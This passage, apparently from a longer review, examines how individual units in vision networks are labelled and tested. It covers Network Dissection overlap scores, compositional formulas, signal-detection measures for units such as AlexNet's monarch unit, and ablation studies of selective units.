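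In a dataset of 10 million pixels, the active region covers about 50,000. If buses cover 100,000 pixels and the active region includes 5,800 of them, the IoU is 5,800 / (50,000 + 100,000 − 5,800) = 0.0402, and the unit can be labelled a bus detector. Yet 88% of its active region lies outside buses, and it is inactive on 94% of bus pixels. The threshold does exclude units unrelated to buses, since a random active region would overlap them by about 500 pixels, for an IoU of 0.003. Random mixtures of units also matched far fewer concepts than the units themselves, but a score just above 0.04 still shows only an association between a unit and a concept.

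Some of the mismatch comes from the measurement. AlexNet's last convolutional feature maps are only 13 positions wide, so an enlarged region cannot follow an object's outline closely. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, give an example from VGG-16 trained on scenes. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer had an IoU of only 0.09 for aeroplanes, but its peak activation separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from all the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on pictures with and without aeroplanes, so it does not show how many false alarms there are for each hit. Still, the unit carries much more information about whether an aeroplane is present than its IoU suggests.

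That study also used a looser activation threshold of 1% and replaced the human-drawn masks with those of a segmentation network, which predicts what each pixel shows. The segmentation network's mean IoU was 0.234 for objects. A unit's score in the 2020 version therefore measures agreement with imperfect masks, and its labels are not strictly comparable with those from 2017.

### Which networks get more labels

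To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues (2017) took the units that people had already been able to describe and asked raters whether each label described most of the unit's top 15 images. Among these units in the scene-trained AlexNet, raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels in Conv1, 54% to 59% in the middle layers and 71% in Conv5. They accepted 82% of the descriptions written by people in Conv1 and 91% in Conv5. Of all units, about 138 of 256 in Conv5 had an automatic label that raters accepted, compared with about 21 of 96 in Conv1.

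To compare networks, Bau and colleagues counted the distinct concepts matched by the units in a layer, so 15 units that match buildings count as one concept. This measures the range of concepts, but not how many units match none. In the 2020 study, the 512 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and eight colours. The units two layers earlier matched fewer kinds of object (28) but slightly more parts (25).

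Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared the last convolutional layers of five architectures. ResNet's units matched the most distinct concepts, followed by those of DenseNet (a network in which each layer also receives the outputs of many earlier ones), VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This order partly reflects layer size, since a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. VGG matched the most concepts relative to its number of units. Networks trained on Places matched more concepts than those trained on ImageNet.

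The training task also affected which concepts the units matched. Some networks learn without human labels, from tasks whose answers come from the images themselves, such as putting the pieces of a picture back in order. These networks had many units for textures but few for objects. A network that learned to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no units for colours, because its input contained none. In AlexNet, tripling the width of the last convolutional layer to 768 units let the layer match many more distinct concepts, with about the same accuracy. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may have reached its limit for separating concepts, or that only a limited number of concepts help with recognising scenes.

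When Zhou and colleagues (2017) retrained the ImageNet version of AlexNet on Places, 139 of its 256 Conv5 units kept their labels. The other 117 changed labels, and in 96 of them the old and new concepts resembled each other in shape, texture or colour. One of the 117 initially responded to white dogs. Its best label changed to "white" and then "crystalline", and it ended up responding to waterfalls. A unit with an object label may therefore respond largely to a simpler property of that object.

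### Logical formulas and free text

A single-word label may also be too narrow. Mu and Andreas (*Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, 2020) kept the activation threshold and IoU but allowed labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They applied the method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places. Unit 106 had the single-word label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts raised the IoU to 0.17 by adding baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, while excluding football fields and railings.

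With 1,105 concepts and three ways to join them (AND, OR and AND NOT), there are about 12 billion possible formulas of up to three concepts. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which at each step extends the ten best formulas with every remaining concept and keeps the ten best results. Each step requires about 33,000 comparisons.

This shortcut can miss the best formula. Suppose a unit's active region is 100 pixels, all on white cars. If 2,000 pixels are white and 2,000 belong to cars, each concept alone has an IoU of 100/2,000 = 0.05. If 120 pixels are both white and on a car, "white AND car" has an IoU of 100/120 = 0.83. But if ten other concepts each score 0.06, beam search drops both "white" and "car" at the first step and never tests the pair.

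La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, present a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU among those with the permitted structure. The search counts pixels with one label separately from pixels with several, because logical operators affect the two differently. For example, AND NOT can remove a pixel from a formula only if the pixel also belongs to the excluded concept. The search uses these counts to estimate the best IoU that any extension of a partial formula could reach, so it can discard unpromising formulas without testing every extension. La Rosa and Gilpin found that 10% to 40% of the formulas from beam search were suboptimal when concepts overlap. Their search guarantees only the best score on the chosen dataset, so the formula it finds can still describe the unit poorly.

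Earlier formulas describe only a unit's highest activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divide the activations into several ranges and find a formula for each.

Other methods don't use a fixed list of concepts. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a program that writes a phrase for each unit. According to *DeViL* (2023), MILAN was trained on more than 50,000 human descriptions of units' 15 top images, with everything outside the active region masked. *DeViL* uses BERTScore, a measure of similarity, to compare its own phrases and MILAN's with the human ones. MILAN averaged 0.362 and DeViL 0.382, but ClipCap, an image-captioning model, reached 0.381. These scores measure agreement with what people wrote about the top images, so a phrase can score well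 even if it misdescribes the unit's weaker responses. Mu and Andreas argue that a logical formula has an advantage here because its score comes directly from labelled data.

### Explained or merely fitted?

Mu and Andreas labelled unit 483 "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". This label scored highest among a vast number of candidates, which is a reason for caution. Allowing longer formulas can never lower the best score, so the rise in average IoU, from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, does not show that units compute such combinations. Mu and Andreas also found that no two units had the same ten-concept formula and took this as evidence of specialisation. But there are more than 10³⁴ such formulas, so small accidental differences between units could lead to different ones. A stricter test would choose each formula on one set of images and score it on another.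 It would also fit formulas to shuffled activations, as Pospisil and colleagues did with their curvature model.

The fit is also weak in absolute terms. If a formula and an active region cover the same number of pixels, an IoU of 0.099 means only about 18% of the active region matches the formula.

Mu and Andreas went beyond fitting in one respect, by editing a picture to test a unit's label. The unit, labelled as water that is not blue, contributes strongly to the score for the scene "swimming hole". When they coloured the water in such a picture blue, the network's answer changed to "grotto", as expected from the "NOT blue" label. However, the answer also changed in other networks trained on Places, which do not contain this unit. Mu and Andreas conclude that the networks had learned a bias in the training photographs. The result is good evidence that these networks use the colour of water,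 but weak evidence about this unit, because many other units could have responded to the same edit.

On this evidence, the label is a description fitted to the unit's activations, with some indirect support for one of its clauses. To explain the unit, an experimenter would have to vary the water's colour in small steps, plot the unit's own activation, and trace which earlier units suppress it when the water is blue. "Not blue" might turn out to mean green, muddy or shaded by trees. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as proof of cause.

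They also found that the network was more accurate on inputs that activated units with higher IoUs, with a correlation of 0.31. This is only weak evidence that these units help the network classify images, because images full of familiar, easily named objects may be easier to classify anyway. Removing the units is a more direct test of whether they help.

### Units without a label

A unit can go unlabelled because the concept list has no good match for it. Zhou and colleagues (2017) mention the corner of a room, which Broden does not include, and the leg of a wooden stool, which is such a small part of a chair that its detector would score poorly on "chair". Mu and Andreas found a unit with the formula "cradle OR bus OR fire escape", which they interpret as a detector for vertical rails, a concept also missing from the list. Curve detectors would have the same problem. Broden's concepts are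 English words without distinctions such as "left" and "top", so none of them names a curve at a particular angle. The curve detector 3b:379 in InceptionV1, one of the most thoroughly tested units in any network, could at best be labelled as something that often contains such a curve.

The activation threshold can also prevent a unit from getting a label. The active region covers about 0.5% of the pixels, which limits the IoU for any concept that covers much more or much less. If sky covers 15% of the pixels, a unit that responds only to sky can score at most 0.5/15 = 0.033, below the 0.04 needed for a label. A concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels also cannot reach 0.04, even if the unit responds to every instance.

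Zhou and colleagues (2017) varied the size of the active region from 0.25% to 4% and found that larger regions produced more colour and texture labels. One unit responded to paintings and another to horses, but the best label for both was "brown" when the regions were large enough. For each unit, both labels are correct because they describe different parts of its range.

A larger vocabulary can fix some of these cases. *CoSy* (2024) notes that Network Dissection and the logical formulas both require human-drawn masks. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) has a model draw the masks instead, so a user can add a concept such as "vertical rails" and run the search again, though someone still has to think of the right concept.

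No list of concepts will produce a simple label for every unit, but a unit without a label may still have a pattern in its responses. A group of units may also represent something together that none of them represents alone, and Network Dissection tests units only one at a time. Mu and Andreas inspected the ten-concept formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 40 of them (31%) responded to at least some unrelated things. Network Dissection can still label such a unit because it reports only the best-matching concept, so a label does not guarantee that a unit responds to one kind of thing.

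## Hits and false alarms over a whole dataset

Researchers can give a unit an object label based on the 60 images that activate it most, or on the top 0.5% of its activations, as Network Dissection does. Gale and colleagues instead tested how well units pick out objects across a whole dataset. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that the network classified correctly, and analysed 5,210 hidden units: 233 in the last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 in the first fully connected layer (fc6) and 2,239 in the second (fc7). Keeping only correctly classified images probably makes the units look better at detecting objects than they are, because it leaves out objects that the network failed to recognise.

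Selectivity measures gave very different results for the same units. In fc7, 1,487 units had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a top-image precision above 0.9. No hidden unit in the three layers was fully selective (localist) for any class.

### Recall, precision and informedness

Signal detection theory treats a unit as an alarm that goes off when its activation exceeds a threshold. If the alarm is for monarch butterflies, a monarch above the threshold is a hit and a monarch below it is a miss. Any other image is a false alarm if it is above the threshold and a correct rejection if it is below. Then

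recall = hits / (hits + misses),

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms),

specificity = correct rejections / (correct rejections + false alarms).

Recall at perfect precision is the share of a class's images that activate a unit more strongly than any image outside the class does. A localist unit scores 1. Gale and colleagues also calculated recall at 95% precision, where up to 5% of the images above the threshold can come from outside the class.

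Informedness is recall + specificity − 1, which equals the share of monarchs above the threshold minus the share of other images above it. It is 0 for a unit that responds equally to both and 1 for a perfect detector. For each unit, Gale and colleagues searched all classes and thresholds for the highest value. This search inflates the score slightly, but with hundreds of images in a typical class, a unit with no information about any class would score below about 0.1.

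### The monarch butterfly unit

In AlexNet, unit fc6.1199 has 59 monarchs among its top 60 images and a class selectivity index of 0.92. However, those 59 are only 4.8% of the 1,241 monarchs in the dataset. The unit's activation is exactly zero for another 72 monarchs (5.8%), which AlexNet classified correctly without any contribution from this unit.

The unit's maximum informedness is 0.82, which is high, but only one image in 581 is a monarch. An informedness of 0.82 could mean, for example, that 90% of monarchs and 8% of other images exceed the threshold. There would then be 0.9 × 1,241 ≈ 1,117 hits and 0.08 × 720,295 ≈ 57,600 false alarms, so 98% of the images above the threshold would not be monarchs. In a test with equal numbers of monarchs and other images, the same threshold would produce 90 hits for every 8 false alarms. At the same recall, hits would outnumber false alarms in the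 full dataset only if fewer than one in 645 of the other images exceeded the threshold.

The table shows how precision falls as the threshold drops. The count for the top 100 images comes from *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019), an earlier conference paper on the same units. The third row is the example above.

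| Images above the threshold | Monarchs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 59 | 98% | 4.8% |
| Top 100 | 95 | 95% | 7.7% |
| About 58,700 (informedness 0.82, if recall is 90%) | 1,117 | 1.9% | 90% |
| About 124,800 (every activation above zero) | 1,169 | 0.9% | 94% |

Gale and colleagues report a false alarm rate above 99% for this unit at its best threshold. They define the rate as the share of non-members above the threshold, but with an informedness of 0.82, that share can be at most 18%. The reported number must be the share of alarms that are false. The accepted manuscript of the journal article labels its graph "False alarm proportion", which is a more accurate name, but keeps the same definition and the "over 99%" figure.

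Even as a share of alarms, that figure is slightly too high. The unit's activation is zero for 72 monarchs, so recall cannot exceed 94.2%, and at most 12.2% of the other images, or about 87,900, can be above the threshold. With 1,169 hits, at most 98.7% of the alarms are then false. A threshold just above zero would give a figure above 99%, but informedness there is only 0.77. The unit with the highest informedness, also for monarchs, scored 0.91, and by the same reasoning at most 98.1% of its alarms can be false. The error hardly affects the argument, since Gale and colleagues put the lowest share for any unit at 96%.

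Average activations support the same conclusion without any threshold. An index of 0.92 means that the average monarch image activates fc6.1199 about 24 times as strongly as the average other image. Other images outnumber monarch images 580 to 1, so monarchs account for only about 4% of the unit's total activation. Images labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total activation of the curve detector 3b:379, but curves are also far more common in photographs than monarchs.

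### A standard that output units also fail

Another monarch unit, fc7.255, had the highest recall at perfect precision of any hidden unit, at 0.08. At least one image of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the monarch images did.

The hidden units' low scores are less damning than they sound, because output units, whose classes are known, also score low before the softmax function. Gale and colleagues reported in 2019 that AlexNet's output unit for goldfinches, among the best in its layer, scored only 8.4% at that stage. The average for the output layer was about 5%, against less than 0.25% in each hidden layer. After softmax, the goldfinch unit scored 95.2% and the output layer's average was about 80%.

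Output units can fail this test even on images the network classifies correctly, because the network classifies each image by comparing the responses of all its output units, while the test compares a single unit's responses across images. Suppose an image of a goldfinch produces a response of 10 in the goldfinch unit and at most 6 in any other, while an image of a second bird produces 12 in the goldfinch unit and 15 in the unit for its own species. The network classifies both correctly, but the goldfinch unit responds more strongly to the other bird, and one such image can lower the unit's score for the whole class.

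A low score on this test is therefore weak evidence against a hidden unit. The monarch unit, fc6.1199, still looks worse than the goldfinch output unit in other respects. It does not respond at all to 72 monarchs, whereas almost all goldfinches activate the goldfinch unit more than most other images do.

### What people saw in the synthesised images

Synthesised images might show what a unit detects even if its activations for different classes overlap. Gale and colleagues showed 333 paid volunteers panels of 100 images, each panel synthesised for one AlexNet unit. The 3,299 panels covered all 256 units in conv5, half the units in fc6 and 995 output units. Five or six people saw each panel and said whether its images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it. The instructions told them to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture.

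| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units where at least 80% said yes | Of these, name matched the class of the most activating photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

The figures for the hidden layers are low but not entirely due to chance. If people had said yes at random about a fifth of the time, fewer than 1% of panels would have reached 80%. The method also misses many units that do have a subject, since about two in five output units failed to reach 80%. If it missed object units in the hidden layers equally often, the true shares would still be only about 7% in conv5 and 5% in fc6.

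The object people agreed on often differed from the one identified by other measures. Everyone saw an object in the images for unit 183 in conv5, and the most common answer was "dogs". The photograph that activated the unit most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor".

These results count only units whose images seem to show an object, so they leave out other interpretable units. A curve detector, for example, should get the answer "no" however clear its images are. The experiment doesn't directly contradict the earlier result for the scene-trained AlexNet, where raters accepted object descriptions for 45% of the conv5 units, because those descriptions came from photographs cropped to the relevant region and that network had learned a different task. It does show that a person who looks only at synthesised images will rarely find an object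 in AlexNet's hidden layers.

### Three bus units

Gale and colleagues also examined units that Network Dissection had labelled as detectors in newer networks. For buses, they took the unit with the highest overlap score in each of three networks and measured its activations on ImageNet, where the relevant classes are school bus, trolleybus and minibus.

| Network and training data | Mean for buses | Mean for other images | Class selectivity index | Buses among the top 60 |
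|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.52 | 0% |
| GoogLeNet, Places-365 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 0.55 | 27% |
| VGG-16, Places-365 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 0.82 | 53% |

All three respond more to buses on average, but none reaches the 75% precision that the 2014 scene study required of an object detector. Gale and colleagues conclude that the label "bus detector" is unjustified. One weakness of their test is that ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so a bus in the background of a picture labelled "traffic light" counts as a false alarm, whereas Network Dissection counts the same bus in the unit's favour. This could explain some of the false alarms, but finding out how many would require looking at the top images.

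### Fully selective units in recurrent networks

Some small networks do contain units that separate a category without error. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) reported them in a recurrent network, whose hidden units feed back into one another so that it can hold several words in memory. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, investigated when such units arise. Their network had 200 hidden units and learned to repeat lists of up to nine words in order. Each word had three letters, with ten options for each position, giving 1,000 possible words.

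After the network was trained on lists drawn from 300 of these words, at least 29 hidden units each responded more to every word with a particular letter than to any word without it. For the unit that detected k, the gap between the two groups was 0.73 on an activation scale of 0 to 1. Such units did not appear when the network learned lists drawn from only 30 words, or when it learned words one at a time.

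Bowers and colleagues explain this by the "superposition catastrophe". Superposition here means activating several patterns together, not storing more features than a layer has units. Suppose word A activates units 1 and 2, B activates 3 and 4, C activates 1 and 3, and D activates 2 and 4. Holding A and B in memory activates all four units, but so does holding C and D, so the active units don't identify the pair. Giving each item its own unit removes the ambiguity. A network trained on only 30 words could get by without such units by selecting the most likely familiar words, which is why it failed on new ones. Training on 300 words left too many possibilities for this to work, and the network developed separate units for letters.

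AlexNet identifies one image at a time, so on this account it does not need such units. Gale and colleagues favour this explanation but acknowledge that the networks' difference in size might matter instead. The tasks also differ in difficulty. The recurrent network received each letter as a single input unit and only had to keep the letters' signals separate, whereas AlexNet has to recognise a butterfly from pixels.

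*Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021), a thesis by one of Gale's co-authors, weakens the explanation further. Martin increased the potential for the superposition catastrophe in recurrent networks, but this did not produce more highly selective units. In networks trained on images of handwritten digits, selectivity depended on how consistently similar images belonged to the same class. When he shuffled the labels of eight of the ten digits, the average maximum informedness fell from 0.50 to 0.29.

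Even perfect selectivity did not show which units the recurrent network depended on for recall. Two of its units detected the letter i, one with a gap of 0.99 and the other with a gap of 0.42. The network still recalled words containing i after Bowers and colleagues removed the first unit, but it failed on all of them when they removed only the second.

### Parts, patterns and many inputs

AlexNet's hidden units may score poorly because they detect parts of objects or local patterns rather than whole classes. A unit that detects an orange wing with black veins, and passes this on as one of thousands of inputs to the next layer, should respond to other things with the same pattern and miss monarch butterflies whose wings are hidden. Whole-class recall would penalise it for both, even if it detected the pattern perfectly.

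Units that each produce mostly false alarms can be accurate together. Suppose three units each respond to 90% of monarchs and 8% of other images, and their errors are independent. All three respond to 0.9³ ≈ 73% of monarchs, or about 905, and to 0.08³ ≈ 0.05% of other images, or about 370, so most of the images that activate all three are monarchs. This is only an illustration, because real units share many of their errors and the next layer adds up weighted activations instead of requiring all the units to respond. But it shows why a network can classify well even if no single unit is a good detector.

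Martin's results support this reply. In his networks with eight shuffled digits, about 4,000 of 6,500 hidden units were most selective for one of the two digits he had not shuffled. The largest of these networks still learned to classify all the training images correctly. Martin points out that the network can recognise a class using units that are most selective for other classes.

The choice of classes matters too. ImageNet divides dogs into more than a hundred breeds, so a unit that responded to all dogs and nothing else would have low precision for any one breed. Gale and colleagues' class-based measures would miss it, although a person could easily name it.

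But the same reply could be made to any low score. Someone who says that fc6.1199 detects a wing pattern has to define the pattern, label it in images of all classes, and count hits and false alarms again. Gale and colleagues attribute the unit's response to an unknown feature but did not run this test.

Signal-detection measures are not always better at finding the units a network uses, either. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not*, compared four measures of face selectivity in a VGG-16 network trained to recognise both faces and objects. One was d′, a standard signal-detection measure of how far apart two sets of responses lie. They ranked the filters in the last convolutional layer by each measure and by the effect of removing them. A simple index of mean responses agreed best with the removal ranking, but the magnitude of the correlation was only 0.29.

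Whether fc6.1199 is a detector thus depends on the claim:

| Claim about fc6.1199 | Result |
|---|---|
| It separates monarchs from all other images | False, as for every hidden unit tested |
| At some threshold, hits outnumber both misses and false alarms | Not shown |
| Its strongest activations nearly always come from monarchs | True for the top 100 images |
| Its activation is informative about monarchs | True, with an informedness of 0.82 |
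| It detects a part or pattern common in monarchs | Plausible but untested |

The second claim is the milder standard that Gale and colleagues consider reasonable for an object detector, but none of their measures tests it directly. Misses far outnumber hits at the threshold for the top 60 images, and false alarms far outnumber hits at the threshold with the highest informedness. Ruling out a suitable threshold in between would require knowing the unit's recall at the point where half its alarms are correct.

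## Removing units and measuring the loss

AlexNet's unit fc6.1199 carries information about monarch butterflies, but this does not show that AlexNet uses that information. The usual test is ablation, in which an experimenter fixes the unit's output at a constant value for every image and measures how much worse the network performs.

### Zero or the mean

Researchers usually remove a unit by fixing its output at either zero or its mean activation. Setting it to zero silences the unit, while using the mean only stops its output from varying between images. Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Setting units to zero did less damage, so they used that method in their other experiments.

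This is probably because zero is an ordinary value for a unit with a ReLU. Suppose each of 100 units gives 10 for one image in ten and zero for the rest, so its mean is 1. A typical image activates about ten of the units strongly. Fixing all 100 at their means makes them all weakly active for every image, a pattern that later layers never received during training.

In other parts of a network, zero can be an unusual value. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, studied DINOv3, a vision transformer that represents each patch of an image as a list of numbers called a token. DINOv3 also has four register tokens, which belong to no patch and provide extra working space. Replacing the registers with zeros lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained on the network's output from 62.0% to 25.4%. Accuracy was 62.1%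 when the registers were replaced with their means, and 62.0% when they were swapped between images. The network therefore needs plausible values in the registers, but not the values for that particular image. The result with zeros alone would have wrongly suggested that it needs the image's own values. Mean replacement can still reveal a real dependence. Applying it to the token that summarises the whole image lowered accuracy to 0.1%, the level of guessing.

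Experimenters also have to choose how to measure performance. Accuracy changes only when the network's answer changes. The loss, the error that training reduces, also rises when the network becomes less confident in a correct answer. They can average either measure over all images or calculate it separately for each class, and this choice led to a disagreement about whether selective units matter.

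### Selectivity and overall harm

Morcos and colleagues tested a small network with two fully connected hidden layers trained on MNIST handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They removed one unit at a time, measured how much the loss on test images rose, and compared the increase with the unit's class selectivity index. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the units in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

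In the MNIST network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from removing it was 0.095, so selectivity was almost useless for predicting harm. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. In the ResNet, removing highly selective feature maps did no more harm than removing others. The results were similar when mutual information replaced the selectivity index.

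The negative correlation is hard to interpret because selectivity rises with depth, while removing units does more harm in early layers. Suppose every early unit has a selectivity index of 0.2 and removing it lowers accuracy by three points, while every late unit has an index of 0.6 and removing it lowers accuracy by one point. Selectivity and harm would then be negatively correlated across the whole network, even though they are unrelated within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed the layers separately, early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation and later layers showed no relationship. The correlation of −0.428 is therefore poor evidence about late layers, where researchers have found most object detectors.

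Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may even harm performance, and that studying such units, or synthesising the images that most activate single units, may be misleading. But they measured selectivity for classes, not features, as they acknowledged. Their analysis would probably count a curve detector such as 3b:379 as unselective, so any harm from removing it would seem to show that selective units matter less than unselective ones.

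In a separate experiment, they removed more and more units in random order. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which can only memorise their training images, lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks with the same architecture and the same CIFAR-10 images, the five that performed best on new images also lost less accuracy as units were removed than the five that performed worst. Removing a single unit from a network that generalises well should therefore usually have little effect.

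### The bed unit

Removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing the average over all classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They removed a unit that responds to beds from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. Overall accuracy went from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom".

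Each of the 365 classes has the same number of test images, so the overall loss is the average of the class losses:

overall loss = (loss for class 1 + … + loss for class 365) / 365.

The two bed-related classes, youth hostel and bedroom, contribute (23 + 15) / 365 = 0.10 points, about half of the total loss of 0.2. Zhou and colleagues report 200 test images per class, so the network classified 46 fewer youth hostels and 30 fewer bedrooms correctly, out of 73,000 images in total.

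This averaging limits how important a selective unit can seem. If a unit is active only for images of one class, setting it to zero affects only those images. Even if the network then gets all of them wrong, overall accuracy falls by at most 1/365, or 0.27 points, and by at most 0.1 points with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A less selective unit has no such limit. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes, so their limit is about ten points, and averaging explains the ResNet result better than the other two.

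Removing any single unit from the three convolutional layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted lowered the network's overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. But in the last of these layers, removing just one unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than ten points for over half the units, and removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. Removing more selective units caused smaller overall losses, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but larger losses for the class most affected.

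### How much of the worst loss is luck?

The largest of 365 losses in class accuracy would be well above zero even if a unit had no special role. Suppose that removing a unit only changes the classification of borderline pictures at random, so that 2% of each class goes from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right. In a class of 200, about four pictures would change each way, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √(4 + 4) ≈ 2.8 pictures, or 1.4 percentage points. The largest of 365 such differences is typically about three standard deviations, so accuracy on some class would appear to drop by about four points. With 100 images per class, the number that Bau and colleagues give for Places-365, the drop would be about six points.

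Luck could therefore account for a good part of a ten-point loss, but not of a 23-point loss. For 23 points to be three standard deviations, the standard deviation would have to be about 15 pictures. About 235 pictures would then have to change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but the class has only 200. The bed unit was also picked as an example from 256 units, which leaves more room for luck. Even so, more than half the youth hostel pictures would have to change for luck to explain the loss.

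As a further check, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions, selecting the worst-affected class for each in the same way, and the largest losses were smaller than for units. They also tested whether a unit's most damaged class is predictable, which it could not be if chance alone determined it. They trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starting weights, fitted a simple classifier to the units of three copies, and used it to predict the most damaged class for the 512 units of the other two.

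| Information about each unit | Correct predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity for each class | 195 of 512 | 38.08% |
| Correlation with each class's predicted probability | 196 of 512 | 38.28% |
| Overlap (IoU) with each labelled concept | 198 of 512 | 38.67% |
| Average of the three predictions | 200 of 512 | 39.06% |

Guessing at random among 365 classes would give one or two correct predictions. A fairer baseline would be to guess the most frequently damaged class every time, but Zhou and colleagues do not report it. They conclude that overlap with concepts is the best predictor, but its lead is only two or three units. The table still shows that a unit's responses help predict which class its removal will damage.

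### How few units a class needs

Removing several units lowers accuracy on a class much more than removing one. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered a given class's accuracy most. On average, the class's accuracy fell by about 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random units barely changed it. They seem to have chosen the units using the same pictures on which they measured the loss, which inflates these figures but not those for random removals, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

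In their 2020 study of VGG-16, Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking the units on training images and measuring the loss on new ones. They set units in the last convolutional layer to zero without retraining, and measured the network's balanced accuracy at telling each class from all the others. Guessing would score 50% on this test and 0.27% on the usual choice among 365 classes. These are their results for "ski resort":

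| Units left in the layer | "Ski resort" against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The scores in the middle column understate the change. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, because the average of 63% and 100% is about 81.4%. By the same reasoning, it recognises about 28% after four removals and 7% after twenty. On average across all 365 classes, removing a class's top 20 units lowered its score to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

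The four most important units for ski resorts match snow, mountains, houses and trees. These units matter for other classes too. If each of the 365 classes has 20 important units, each of the 512 units is important for about 14 classes on average. An experiment that removed no units also supports the ranking. Bau and colleagues made tiny changes to 1,000 pictures so that the network misclassified them. Activations changed most in the units they had ranked as important for the correct class or for the wrong answer.

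In an earlier paper, *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) tested how many feature maps contain enough information to recognise a class. They took the 256 feature maps in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and reduced each to its largest value. For each of 20 kinds of object, they trained a linear classifier on all 256 values and ranked the maps by the size of their weights. They then trained new classifiers on only the top map, the top two, the top three and so on. They measured performance by average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall.

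The median class needed ten maps to reach half of its full performance and 40 to reach 90%. "Person" needed one and 15, while "sofa" needed 25 and 100. The result for "person" is less impressive because people are the most common class in the collection, and even a random ranking has an average precision equal to the class's share of the images. The 50 best maps for one class overlapped little with the 50 best for another, except when the classes were related.

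Agrawal and colleagues concluded that a few maps resemble grandmother cells for classes such as bicycles and cats, but that most of the code is distributed. Because they trained new classifiers, their counts show which maps contain information about a class, but not which maps AlexNet's later layers use. They also did not test whether the remaining maps would do as well if the best ones were removed.

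### Necessary, sufficient or replaceable

A unit is necessary for a class if the network does worse on the class without it. A set of units is sufficient if the network still recognises the class with the rest of the layer removed. A unit is redundant if others already do the same job. Removing a single unit tests only necessity, so it can miss units that contribute to the class but are redundant.

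Suppose units A and B both output 1 for buses and 0 for everything else. In one network, the next layer detects a bus if either unit is active, while in another it does so only if both are.

| Output for a bus | Both present | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: ReLU(A + B − 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both needed: ReLU(A + B − 1.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

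If any output above zero counts as a bus, removing either unit from the first network does not reduce its performance, although the two units together provide all of it. In the second network, removing either unit eliminates all of the performance, so adding the two losses gives twice the true total. Losses from single removals therefore cannot be added up to find what share of the performance a group of units provides.

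Both kinds of effect are easy to see in a tiny network that Meyes, Lu and colleagues trained on handwritten digits for *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019). The network had two hidden layers, of 20 and ten units, and an accuracy of 94.6%. Removing one unit from the first layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 points, mostly on four digits, while removing another lowered it by only 1.4. Removing a third lowered it by 11.6 points, almost entirely on the digit 1. About 11% of the test images are ones, so without that unit the network must have misclassified nearly all of them. Measured by overall accuracy, this unit is only moderately important, although it is the easiest to describe.

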